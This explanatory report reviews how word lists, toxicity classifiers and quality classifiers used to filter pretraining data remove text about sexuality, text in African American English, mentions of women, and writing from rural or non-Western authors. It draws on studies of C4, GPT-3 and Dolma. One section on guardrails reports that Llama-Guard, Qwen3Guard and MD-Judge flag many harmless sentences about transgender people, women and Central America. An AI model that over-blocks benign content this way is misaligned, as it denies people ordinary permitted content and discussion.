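A classifier can make few mistakes and still remove mostly harmless text, because harmless text is much more common than toxic text. If 0.6% of a million documents are toxic, a classifier that catches 90% of those 6,000 documents removes 5,400. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 994,000 harmless documents, it removes another 19,880. Only 21% of the 25,280 documents it removes are toxic.

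Raising the threshold reduces both numbers. The second column below assumes that the classifier then catches 70% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents removed | 5,400 | 4,200 |
| Harmless documents removed | 19,880 | 1,988 |
| Toxic share of what is removed | 21% | 68% |
| Toxic documents left | 600 | 1,800 |
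| Toxic share of what is left | 0.06% | 0.18% |

The lower threshold cuts the corpus's share of toxic text to a tenth of what it was, but it also removes 2% of the harmless documents. A developer with plenty of text may find that loss acceptable, but it becomes a problem when it mostly affects particular groups of people.

Suppose that 50,000 of the million documents come from one group, that they are toxic as often as the rest, and that the classifier wrongly flags 6% of the group's harmless documents and 2% of everyone else's. It then removes 2,982 harmless documents and 270 toxic ones from the group, so only 8% of the group's removed documents are toxic. The group's share of the corpus falls only slightly, from 5% to 4.8%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the group's harmless documents, the share would fall to 3.6%. A threefold difference in error rates is unfair to the group's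 writers, but it does not by itself remove the group from the corpus. The difference matters more if several filters have the same fault or if the errors concentrate on one subject.

Overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem, as with the agreement figure for Liang's small models. The classifier labels 98.0% of documents correctly when error rates are equal, and 97.8% when the group's rate is 6%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.4%. Arnett and colleagues point out this weakness in their own results. Celadon scored 98.5% of passages correctly for discrimination by ability, but 97.9% of passages in its training data had a score of 0 on that measure. When they weighted accuracy to allow for the rarity of higher scores, it fell to about 70%.

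Human checks suggest that the low share of toxic text in the example is realistic. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They appended each statement to the opening of every document and used a language model to compute how likely it was as a continuation. If a statement was likely enough, the document became a candidate for removal. Eleven people from their company then read a sample. Of the documents marked for removal, 9.43% were harmful, 83.16% were harmless, and 5.86% discussed or opposed harmful views. Of those marked for keeping, 0.66% were harmful. Harmful text was therefore about fourteen times as common among the documents marked for removal, but roughly nine in ten of them were not harmful.

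### What the methods cannot detect

A word list treats every use of a word alike. Arnett and colleagues found many instances of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, all referring to a female dog or other animal. A list also removes a dictionary entry about a slur, a court report that quotes one, and a post by someone who has reclaimed one as a name for their own group. It misses hostility expressed in polite words, such as "People from that country are happiest in simple jobs, and it is kinder to say so."

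Simple classifiers can weigh several words together, but many ignore word order. "She is kind, you are not stupid" and "You are stupid, she is not kind" contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that only counts words must give them the same score. Models that process words in sequence can tell such sentences apart. They still have trouble identifying intention, because a text that condemns racism shares much of its vocabulary with racist text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention flagged for mentioning "self-harm". It proposes separate labels for harmful text and for text that only discusses a harmful subject, across five kinds of harm.

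Whether a slur is an insult or a friendly greeting often depends on who is speaking to whom, which may not be clear from a web page. Filtering sentence by sentence removes even more context. If an article quotes a racist remark and then explains what is wrong with it, Dolma's filter may delete the quotation and keep the explanation.

Better instructions can help with some of this. Llama was instructed to give a score of 0 to passages that mention stereotypes or violence objectively, and the people who scored the first passages disregarded slurs in themselves, so that the classifier would learn to detect bias rather than particular words. But Llama remained very sensitive to any description of a violent event, which is a problem when it reads old newspapers.

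### Cost and transparency

A word list needs very little computing. Soldaini and colleagues reproduced C4's filtering rules using 122 hours of processor time per terabyte. At that rate, one machine with 192 virtual processors could filter 200 terabytes in about five days. On a single high-end graphics processor, Celadon scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205. Scoring 1.1 billion passages, the number of documents C4 was filtered from, would take Celadon 38 days and Llama more than four years on that processor. Large developers have thousands of such processors, so the computing a small classifier needs is no longer much of a reason for them to use a list instead.

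The better argument for word lists is that outsiders can inspect them and repeat their results. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Google's lawyers did not allow C4's creators to release the corpus, so the creators published their code and others used it to rebuild the corpus. Nobody could rebuild a corpus filtered with a private service such as Perspective if its owner changed or withdrew the model. Anyone can rerun a published classifier such as Celadon, though a score alone does not show why a page failed.

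Developers can also combine the methods. Ngo and colleagues recommend using a narrower word list alongside a model that uses context. Soldaini and colleagues report that OpenAI used word-based rules and its own classifiers to remove erotic and other prohibited material from GPT-4's training data, although Stranisci and Hardmeier list GPT-4 among models with no reported filtering strategy.

Faults in a word list are easier to find than faults in a classifier. Ngo and colleagues adapted a public list of bad words and had to edit it so that it would not remove text for describing people as, for example, "asian" or "canadian". Anyone who reads the original list can spot such entries and delete them. To find the equivalent fault in a classifier, Reichert and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of comments that people had already labelled by the identities mentioned in them.

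## Whose texts do word lists and toxicity classifiers remove?

Word lists and toxicity classifiers are more likely to remove pages about sex and sexuality, text with the vocabulary of African American English, and sentences that mention women. The evidence varies a good deal in quality. Some studies count text written by members of a group, and others count text about the group, and a filter can treat the two differently.

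### What C4's word list removed

The best-known evidence is about C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares versions of the corpus built with and without the word list Shutterstock used to filter its search suggestions. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing long pages more often than short ones.

The auditors used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 of these pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, to find out what the pages were about. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care. If the sample is typical, the list removed about 9 million pages of the kind found in the sexual clusters and 21 million others.

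The 31% is only a rough guide to how many removals were justified. Some of the remaining clusters consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch. But a sexual cluster can include a sex education page that shares its vocabulary with pornography.

### Pages that mention sexual orientation

The auditors then searched for 22 patterns that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "African American". For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, between the mention and removal:

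PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between the removal rate of pages with the mention and the removal rate of all pages. The list removed 7.6% of all pages. If it removed 30% of the pages containing some word, the ratio would be about 4 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, about 1.4. A word with no connection to removal has a PMI of 0.

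The words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual") had the highest values, and words for race and ethnicity had lower ones. Since "heterosexual" is in the top group, the list seems to penalise pages about sexuality in general, as well as pages about minorities. Some of the patterns were also too broad. The one for "blacks" matches "black" in any sense, including the colour, so the result for race probably understates the effect on pages about Black people.

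A high removal rate could mean that many of these pages were pornographic, so the auditors read a sample of the removed pages. They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 50 pages for each word, which would give 95% confidence intervals of about 13 to 35% and 24 to 50%.

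So most of these removed pages were probably the kind of material the list was meant to remove. But if between a fifth and a third of the pages a filter removes on a subject are mistakes, it still loses a lot of ordinary writing about that subject. The auditors recommended against using word lists on web text at all, but their evidence doesn't quite justify this, because they didn't compare the list with another filter that removes the same amount of pornography.

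### Pages in African American English

African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with its own consistent grammar. Speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home", and use "be" for habitual actions, as in "he be driving".

The auditors couldn't know who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect with an existing detector. This detector had been trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census figures on race and ethnicity. It gives a probability for each of four categories, and the auditors assigned every page to the most likely one.

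| Category | Share removed by the word list | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These rates are approximate. White-aligned pages make up nearly the whole corpus, so the overall removal rate should be close to their rate of about 6.3%, but the document totals give 7.6%. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same detector to recount the African American English pages in both versions of C4. They found 447,032 in the version made without the word list and 280,604 in the version made with it, a loss of 37% rather than the earlier 42%. Either figure is about six times the rate for White-aligned pages.

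Part of the reason is that the list includes a respelled racial slur that many Black Americans use among themselves as a friendly form of address, and one friendly use removes the page. Page length is an unlikely explanation, because Deas and colleagues found that in another web corpus, RedPajama-v2, pages confidently labelled as African American English were shorter on average than White-aligned ones. Length alone should therefore have made their removal less frequent. The auditors don't explain the 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English.

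African American English was already rare in the data, and the word list made it rarer. Deas and colleagues found that about one page in 880 was labeled as African American English before the list was applied, and about one in 1,300 afterwards. In RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering, the share is about one in 550. Most of the scarcity arises because people use the dialect more in speech and on social media than on the kind of pages Common Crawl collects.

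The list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Deas and colleagues used a program to detect 17 grammatical features in the labelled pages, and all of them were less frequent after filtering. The missing "is", the most common feature before filtering, became far less common. Deas and colleagues suggest that the losses may differ by region and class, since speakers don't all use the same features.

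### How far to trust the dialect detector

The detector was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. Its makers recommend accepting a label only if its probability is at least 80%, but the C4 auditors gave each page the most likely of the four labels, however low its probability. Only about 60,000 pages in C4 had a probability of 50% or more for African American English, which is at most about a fifth of the pages that received that label.

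Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of the dialect, all trained in linguistics, to judge 1,054 texts, most of them from the more confidently labelled pages. The speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts labelled with a probability between 50 and 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts mislabelled with high confidence were lists of search terms and names of performers, such as Lil Wayne. A stricter threshold would therefore have made the C4 audit worse, at least for pages like these.

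The 42% is the removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from areas with many Black residents. The rate for real African American English could be higher or lower. Rap lyrics are another possible explanation for the gap, because they contain many listed words. Nearly 15% of the labelled pages in unfiltered C4 overlapped substantially with known hip hop lyrics, compared with 12% in the filtered version. These shares imply that the list removed about half of the lyric pages and about 35% of the others. Lyrics explain only a little of the gap, although the collection of known lyrics was incomplete and some of the other pages must contain lyrics too.

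The list also did some of what its users wanted, as the native speakers rated fewer of the remaining texts as inappropriate for a model to write, or as stereotyping. They still judged 28.9% inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping, but the three agreed with each other hardly more than chance on these two questions, so the exact figures mean little. They agreed much better on whether a native speaker had written a text, and judged this unlikely for 51% of the filtered texts with dialect features. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. A page count alone doesn't reveal this problem, because it includes imitations along with genuine texts.

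### Why classifiers learn to distrust identity words

A toxicity classifier can learn from its examples to treat certain words as signs of toxicity, much as a word list does. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, described this problem in a Jigsaw classifier that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The classifier had learned from 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

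The table gives their figures for several words. The last column adds an estimate of how often a comment containing the word was toxic, assuming that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in their test data. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
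| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 60% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 50% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 40% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 25% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 20% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A classifier that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right more often than wrong on these comments. This rule causes errors when a developer applies it to other text, where most uses of the word are ordinary. The table also shows that the bias doesn't follow minority status in any simple way. "Bisexual" was less common in toxic comments than elsewhere in the collection, so its frequency there would not lead a classifier to penalise it.

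To test their explanation, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented words harmlessly, and trained the classifier again. They also trained a control with 4,620 random passages. Then they put identity words into simple sentences such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [word]", and measured how often a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one. It did so in 95.2% of pairs with the original classifier, 96.0% with the rebalanced one and 94.6% with the control. The three performed almost equally on ordinary comments. The improvement is small and the sentences are artificial, but the control makes it fairly clear that the choice of examples helped, rather than the extra text. The classifier was an early one, but the later models that Reichert and colleagues trained on Civil Comments had the same fault.

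### Why classifiers learn to distrust dialect

The bias against identity words can arise even if every label is correct, but with dialect the labels themselves may be wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. In both, tweets that the dialect detector rated as more likely to be African American English were also more likely to have the main label for abusive language. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

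They trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. The first classifier also passed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in White-aligned English as harmless, but only 1.1% of those in African American English. A filter built this way would remove more harmless text from Black writers and leave in more abuse from white ones.

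These error rates depend on the crowdworkers' labels being correct. If the workers wrongly labelled some harmless dialect tweets offensive, the real error rate for the dialect would be higher than 46.3%. The first collection is also an extreme case. Its makers searched Twitter for terms from HateBase, and 77% of the tweets they gathered were labelled "offensive", so nearly every dialect tweet in it contained the sort of word that the classifier was learning to penalise.

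Sap and colleagues therefore also ran both classifiers on ordinary tweets. The classifiers labeled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive about twice as often as White-aligned ones. In a separate group of 4,132 people who had stated their own race, the classifiers labeled Black users' tweets this way about 1.5 times as often as white users' tweets. This test needs no dialect detector, so it is stronger evidence of a racial difference, though it still rests on the assumption that Black users are not more abusive on average. Jigsaw's Perspective classifier behaved similarly on single sentences, scoring "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

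To see whether the labellers were at fault, the team asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate 1,351 of the tweets. One set of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to think about the author's likely race. When rating tweets in African American English, the first set judged that the tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The share was 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to think about race.

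So the same words got different labels depending on what the reader knew about the writer. The experiment does not show which labels were right. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of the participants were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about the author can also strengthen a labeller's prejudices.

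Later work has mostly confirmed these results. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets, one of which Davidson and Weber had helped to make. All five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examined how labellers' beliefs affect their ratings, and found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closest to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs.

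Most of this evidence is about tweets, whereas pretraining filters run on web pages. The most relevant study is by Deas and colleagues, who ran 16 automatic filters, including several for toxicity, on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to pages labelled as African American English than to pages labelled as White-aligned. These labels have the weaknesses already described, but the team also tested texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations in the dialect higher than tweets and rap lyrics. The transcripts have the dialect's grammar but less of its slang and respelling, which suggests that the filters react mainly to vocabulary.

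### Do newer systems read the context?

A large model should be able to tell an insult from a greeting, and newer systems do this better than a word list. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews how far this improvement goes and describes results from HateCheck, a set of hand-written test sentences published in 2021. Hateful and harmless sentences in the set often share the same offensive word. Four systems of that time, two of them commercial, handled harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly, but were right only 18 to 40% of the time when sentences used reclaimed slurs harmlessly.

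Unbalanced training examples may explain the contrast. People swear harmlessly all over the internet, so a classifier's training set contains many harmless examples of common swear words. Friendly uses of a slur come mostly from one community, and the training set may contain few of them. Another result in the review has a similar source. Researchers scored tweets by well-known American drag queens, who often insult each other in fun, and found that a significant number of the accounts came out as more toxic than those of white nationalists, who can express contempt politely.

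Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful text. They compared how well each system ranked hateful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones with the accuracy of a single native speaker. The system did reliably worse than the speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

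Two of the three researchers work for the vendor Tuteliq. The sentences were chosen to be difficult, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary text. But they make it unlikely that replacing an old classifier with a current guard model would solve the problem by itself.

### Which named people disappear

Filters can remove mentions of people who never write online. To measure this, Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for named people in five samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They linked the names to Wikidata, a public database connected with Wikipedia, to find each person's gender and origin. The samples contained an average of 128,000 mentions, two-thirds of them of Western men. The study uses "post-colonial" for people born in formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

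The benchmark of Stranisci and Hardmeier covers seven filters. Two are word lists and three are toxicity classifiers, and the table gives the share of mentions that each of these five removed. The other two judge quality and behave quite differently, and the next section covers filters of that kind.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
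| Shutterstock's list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |

All five filters removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. Four of them did the same for post-colonial women and men, while Perspective removed both equally. Origin had no consistent effect. HateBase removed more mentions of post-colonial people, presumably because it is mainly a list of racial insults, but Shutterstock's list removed more mentions of Westerners.

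Despite these ratios, the lists barely change women's share of the mentions in the corpus. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with Shutterstock's list, the harshest of the five. A developer who wanted more mentions of women would gain far more by finding new sources than by dropping the list.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the filters removed. For men, the occupations removed most often were much the same as the most common ones in the whole sample, such as actor, writer and politician. For Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. "Model" rose in the same way among post-colonial women. Much of the difference between the sexes may therefore come from filters removing pornography, as their users intended.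 The researchers accept that this is not necessarily bad, and don't calculate how large the difference would be without those removals.

Shutterstock's list probably also removed some men only because they were called Dick. Without those errors the gap would be wider.

Profanity-check and fastText often flagged different sentences, but profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and fastText flagged 77%. All three seem to flag a small core of abusive sentences, while the removal of a larger number depends on which classifier the developer chooses. That choice affects women more than men, since Dolma's classifier removed three times as large a share of Western women as of Western men, while Perspective removed nearly equal shares.

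The benchmark covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, which has more men than women and more Westerners than people from elsewhere. It can't test whether a filter removes a sentence about "Somali women" or "my trans neighbour", since neither phrase names an individual.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit that covers such general mentions. They tested four filters: Shutterstock's list, the HateBase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which screen users' messages to a deployed model and the model's replies. These were Meta's Llama-Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from academic research. If a guardrail has the same bias as a filter, a group's concerns may be rare in the training data and then also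 blocked when people use the model.

The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged among those mentioning different groups. "Cisgender" describes people who are not transgender.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| HateBase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
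| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The audit concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Its figures support this for the three guardrails and for Shutterstock's list, which is mostly sexual vocabulary. The other three filters flag mentions of men and women at nearly the same rate, and HateBase flags transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because the insults it lists target other groups.

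According to the audit's description, the researchers calculated these percentages only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, which is why they are much higher than those in the benchmark. Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in that set, but this figure does not show what share of all sentences about transgender people the list would remove.

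Rates of this kind can even be higher for a group that loses fewer sentences to the word list. Suppose that 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B. The filters together flag 20 sentences about A and 200 about B, and the word list accounts for 15 of the 20 and 100 of the 200. The list's rate is then 75% for A and 50% for B, although it removed more sentences about B.

The benchmark removes most of this doubt for women, because it counted all mentions and found a difference in the same direction. The audit has no such check for transgender people or for Central America. Oddly, a list and two guardrails flagged nearly every sentence about Central America, most likely because many of the sentences are alike, perhaps copies of the same advertisement. The researchers describe checks for language and length but no removal of duplicates.

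If each sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, as described, the four rates for any group must add up to at least 100%. They add up to 77.3% for cisgender mentions and 76.9% for men. Either the description or the figures must be wrong, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

The two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are more likely to be borderline or harmless than sentences that every system flags. Neither percentage is therefore an error rate for the web.

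An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose several systems flag 600 of 1,000 sentences, and readers would keep half of those. Only one system flags the other 400, and readers would keep 95% of them. Readers would then keep 68% of all 1,000 sentences, but 90.5% of a sample that drew nine-tenths of its sentences from those flagged by only one system.

The study also had only two readers. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but since both wanted to keep most of them, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. The researchers consider two readers enough to show that people often disagree with the systems, but too few to represent how judgments vary between cultures and groups.

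The students could also want to keep a sentence they found harmful, because they had to weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, including one about how doctors examine warts that Dolma's classifier had flagged, and 54 for their political viewpoints. They wanted to keep 22 so that sex workers would remain visible, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad that many developers would remove without hesitation.

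This helps to explain why the audit's results seem so much worse for filters than those of the hand check of C4, in which only 22% and 36% of the removed pages were harmless. The C4 reviewers judged whether a whole page was offensive or sexual, and they looked only at removed pages containing one of two words that are common in pornography. A harmless sentence can easily come from a pornographic page. To produce an error rate that developers could use, more readers, including members of the groups concerned, would need to judge a random sample of everything a filter removed, page by page.

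## Whose writing does a quality classifier prefer?

A quality classifier learns from examples of good text and gives higher scores to web pages that resemble them. Writing by people who share the style and subjects of those examples is therefore more likely to stay in the corpus, even if the developer names no group to exclude. Researchers have found that such filters tend to favour writing by journalists, historians and people who work in software, as well as by students at schools in wealthier and more urban places. Subject matter seems to affect the scores more than where a writer lives.

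### How GPT-3's classifier worked

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier OpenAI used to filter training data for GPT-3. Its good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of popular pages linked from Reddit. Its bad examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, which nobody had judged individually, so they presumably included plenty of decent pages. The classifier, a logistic regression, scored each page between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the good examples.

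OpenAI didn't use a fixed threshold. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones. It kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. With the function OpenAI used, this works out as:

chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)^α

OpenAI set α to 9 so that the filter would keep mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the examples. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) applied the same rule to an open corpus with a different classifier and an α of 3.

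| Score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The random element gives every page some chance, but with α at 9 a page that scores 0 survives only about once in 500 draws. The Pile's developers decided how strictly to filter partly by how much text they needed. They chose an α of 3, which gave them that amount by keeping 24% of their documents. A value of 9 would have kept 6%.

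### The school newspaper study

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) begins by examining who wrote the good examples. Wikipedia's editors have a persistent gender imbalance, and few live in rural areas. Of the ten people mentioned most often in its English edition, seven are US presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. WebText was unavailable, so the researchers examined its open copy, OpenWebText. They found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most. The Reddit users whose votes selected these documents were 71% male in 2016, and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

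To see whose writing such examples favour, the team rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they are all one genre, and a school's address links its articles to census data. The rebuilt classifier was 91.7% accurate at telling its good examples from ordinary web text.

The researchers had enough data on 968 of the schools to run a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to a school's average score when the other factors stay the same. One point in the table equals 0.01 on the classifier's scale.

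| Factor | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | 14 percentage points more rural: about 1 point lower |
| Share of local adults with a degree | 0.059 | 17 percentage points more: 1 point higher |
| Median home value, on a doubling scale | 0.010 | Twice the value: 1 point higher |
| Number of students, on a doubling scale | 0.006 | Four times as many: about 1 point higher |
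| Public rather than private school | 0.015 | 1.5 points higher |

Each effect is modest, and together the factors explain only about 14% of the variance in the schools' average scores, but the effects can add up. For example, the regression predicts an average score of about 0.23 for an invented public school with 300 students and 16 students per teacher, in a county that is 90% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. It predicts about 0.36 for an invented public school with 2,400 students and the same student-teacher ratio, in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000.

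Under GPT-3's rule, an article that scores 0.23 has a 0.6% chance of staying in the corpus, and one that scores 0.36 has a 1.2% chance. The second school's typical article is twice as likely to be kept, although the filter would delete nearly everything from both schools. The ratio is rough because scores vary widely within each school, and most of the articles kept would be high-scoring ones.

Subject matter had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The regression on schools doesn't include subject or length, so students at wealthier schools may score higher partly because they write longer articles or more about politics. The sample isn't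 random, since all the schools used the same website template, and the census figures describe neighbourhoods rather than individual students.

### Do the scores match other ideas of quality?

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with three human standards of quality. For one of these, they scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly, and the samples were probably large enough to detect even a small difference.

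Next they scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The correlation between the examiners' grades and the classifier's scores was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more than the grade. Among essays with the same grade, those on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored about 69 points higher than those on whether it is best to travel in a group. Essays on travel tended to describe personal experiences.

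The classifier gave high scores to Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and novels, but it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower, even below a collection of self-published fiction. These low scores are more surprising because some of the prize-winning books came from the same collection as the classifier's examples of good text.

OpenAI used the filter to select text that would train a better model, and never presented it as a measure of truth or literary merit. Brown and colleagues report that the filter lowered prediction error on several kinds of text. But the comparisons show that "quality" is a misleading name for what the classifier measures, which is closer to how much a text resembles news, reference works and published prose.

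### Which occupations and regions lose most

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied a much wider range of authors than those of high school newspapers, using the pages on which websites describe their creators. They found 10.3 million websites with such a page in Common Crawl and paired each description with another page from the same site. Programs then extracted from the descriptions each creator's interests and location and, for individuals, their occupation or other social role. About a quarter of the sites belonged to individuals and the rest to organisations.

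The researchers tested ten filters on the paired pages. Four were classifiers, including a version of GPT-3's, each with a different set of good examples. A fifth measured how well a simple model of Wikipedia's language predicted a page. The others were a set of fixed rules from DeepMind's Gopher model and four programs that detect English. For each classifier, they calculated the share of each group's pages that a developer would remove by deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, and the share that would remain if the developer kept only the highest-scoring 10%. A group that the classifier treated like everyone else would have 10% in both columns.

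| Good examples | Most often in the deleted 10% | Most often in the retained 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and popular links, as for GPT-3 | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Popular links from Reddit | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
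| Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

A classifier's preferences match its training examples fairly closely. Classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit favour people who make games, and those trained on Wikipedia favour prize-winners and opera singers. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average. Not every result favoured the powerful, since all ten filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations'. This may be because many companies publish short pages full of product details.

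These percentages don't show how much useful writing each group lost. When Lucy and colleagues read samples from the topics that filters removed most often, they found many lists of product names and specifications, often from pages that had relied on pictures. Many of the deleted pages by home inspectors are probably advertisements, which a developer may be happy to lose. But among the occupations a filter scored lowest, pages that used more of the occupation's vocabulary scored no higher than the rest, or scored lower. Such a filter could also remove a home inspector's useful explanation of damp or wiring.

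Asia lost the largest share of its pages of any region, mainly to the rules and the language detectors. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. The language detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Asia lost more partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites dealt with industrial products and equipment, which several filters scored low. But Asian pages still did worst with all four language detectors after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some pages mixed English with another language, and the detectors also misclassified English text containing foreign names as non-English. The researchers found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

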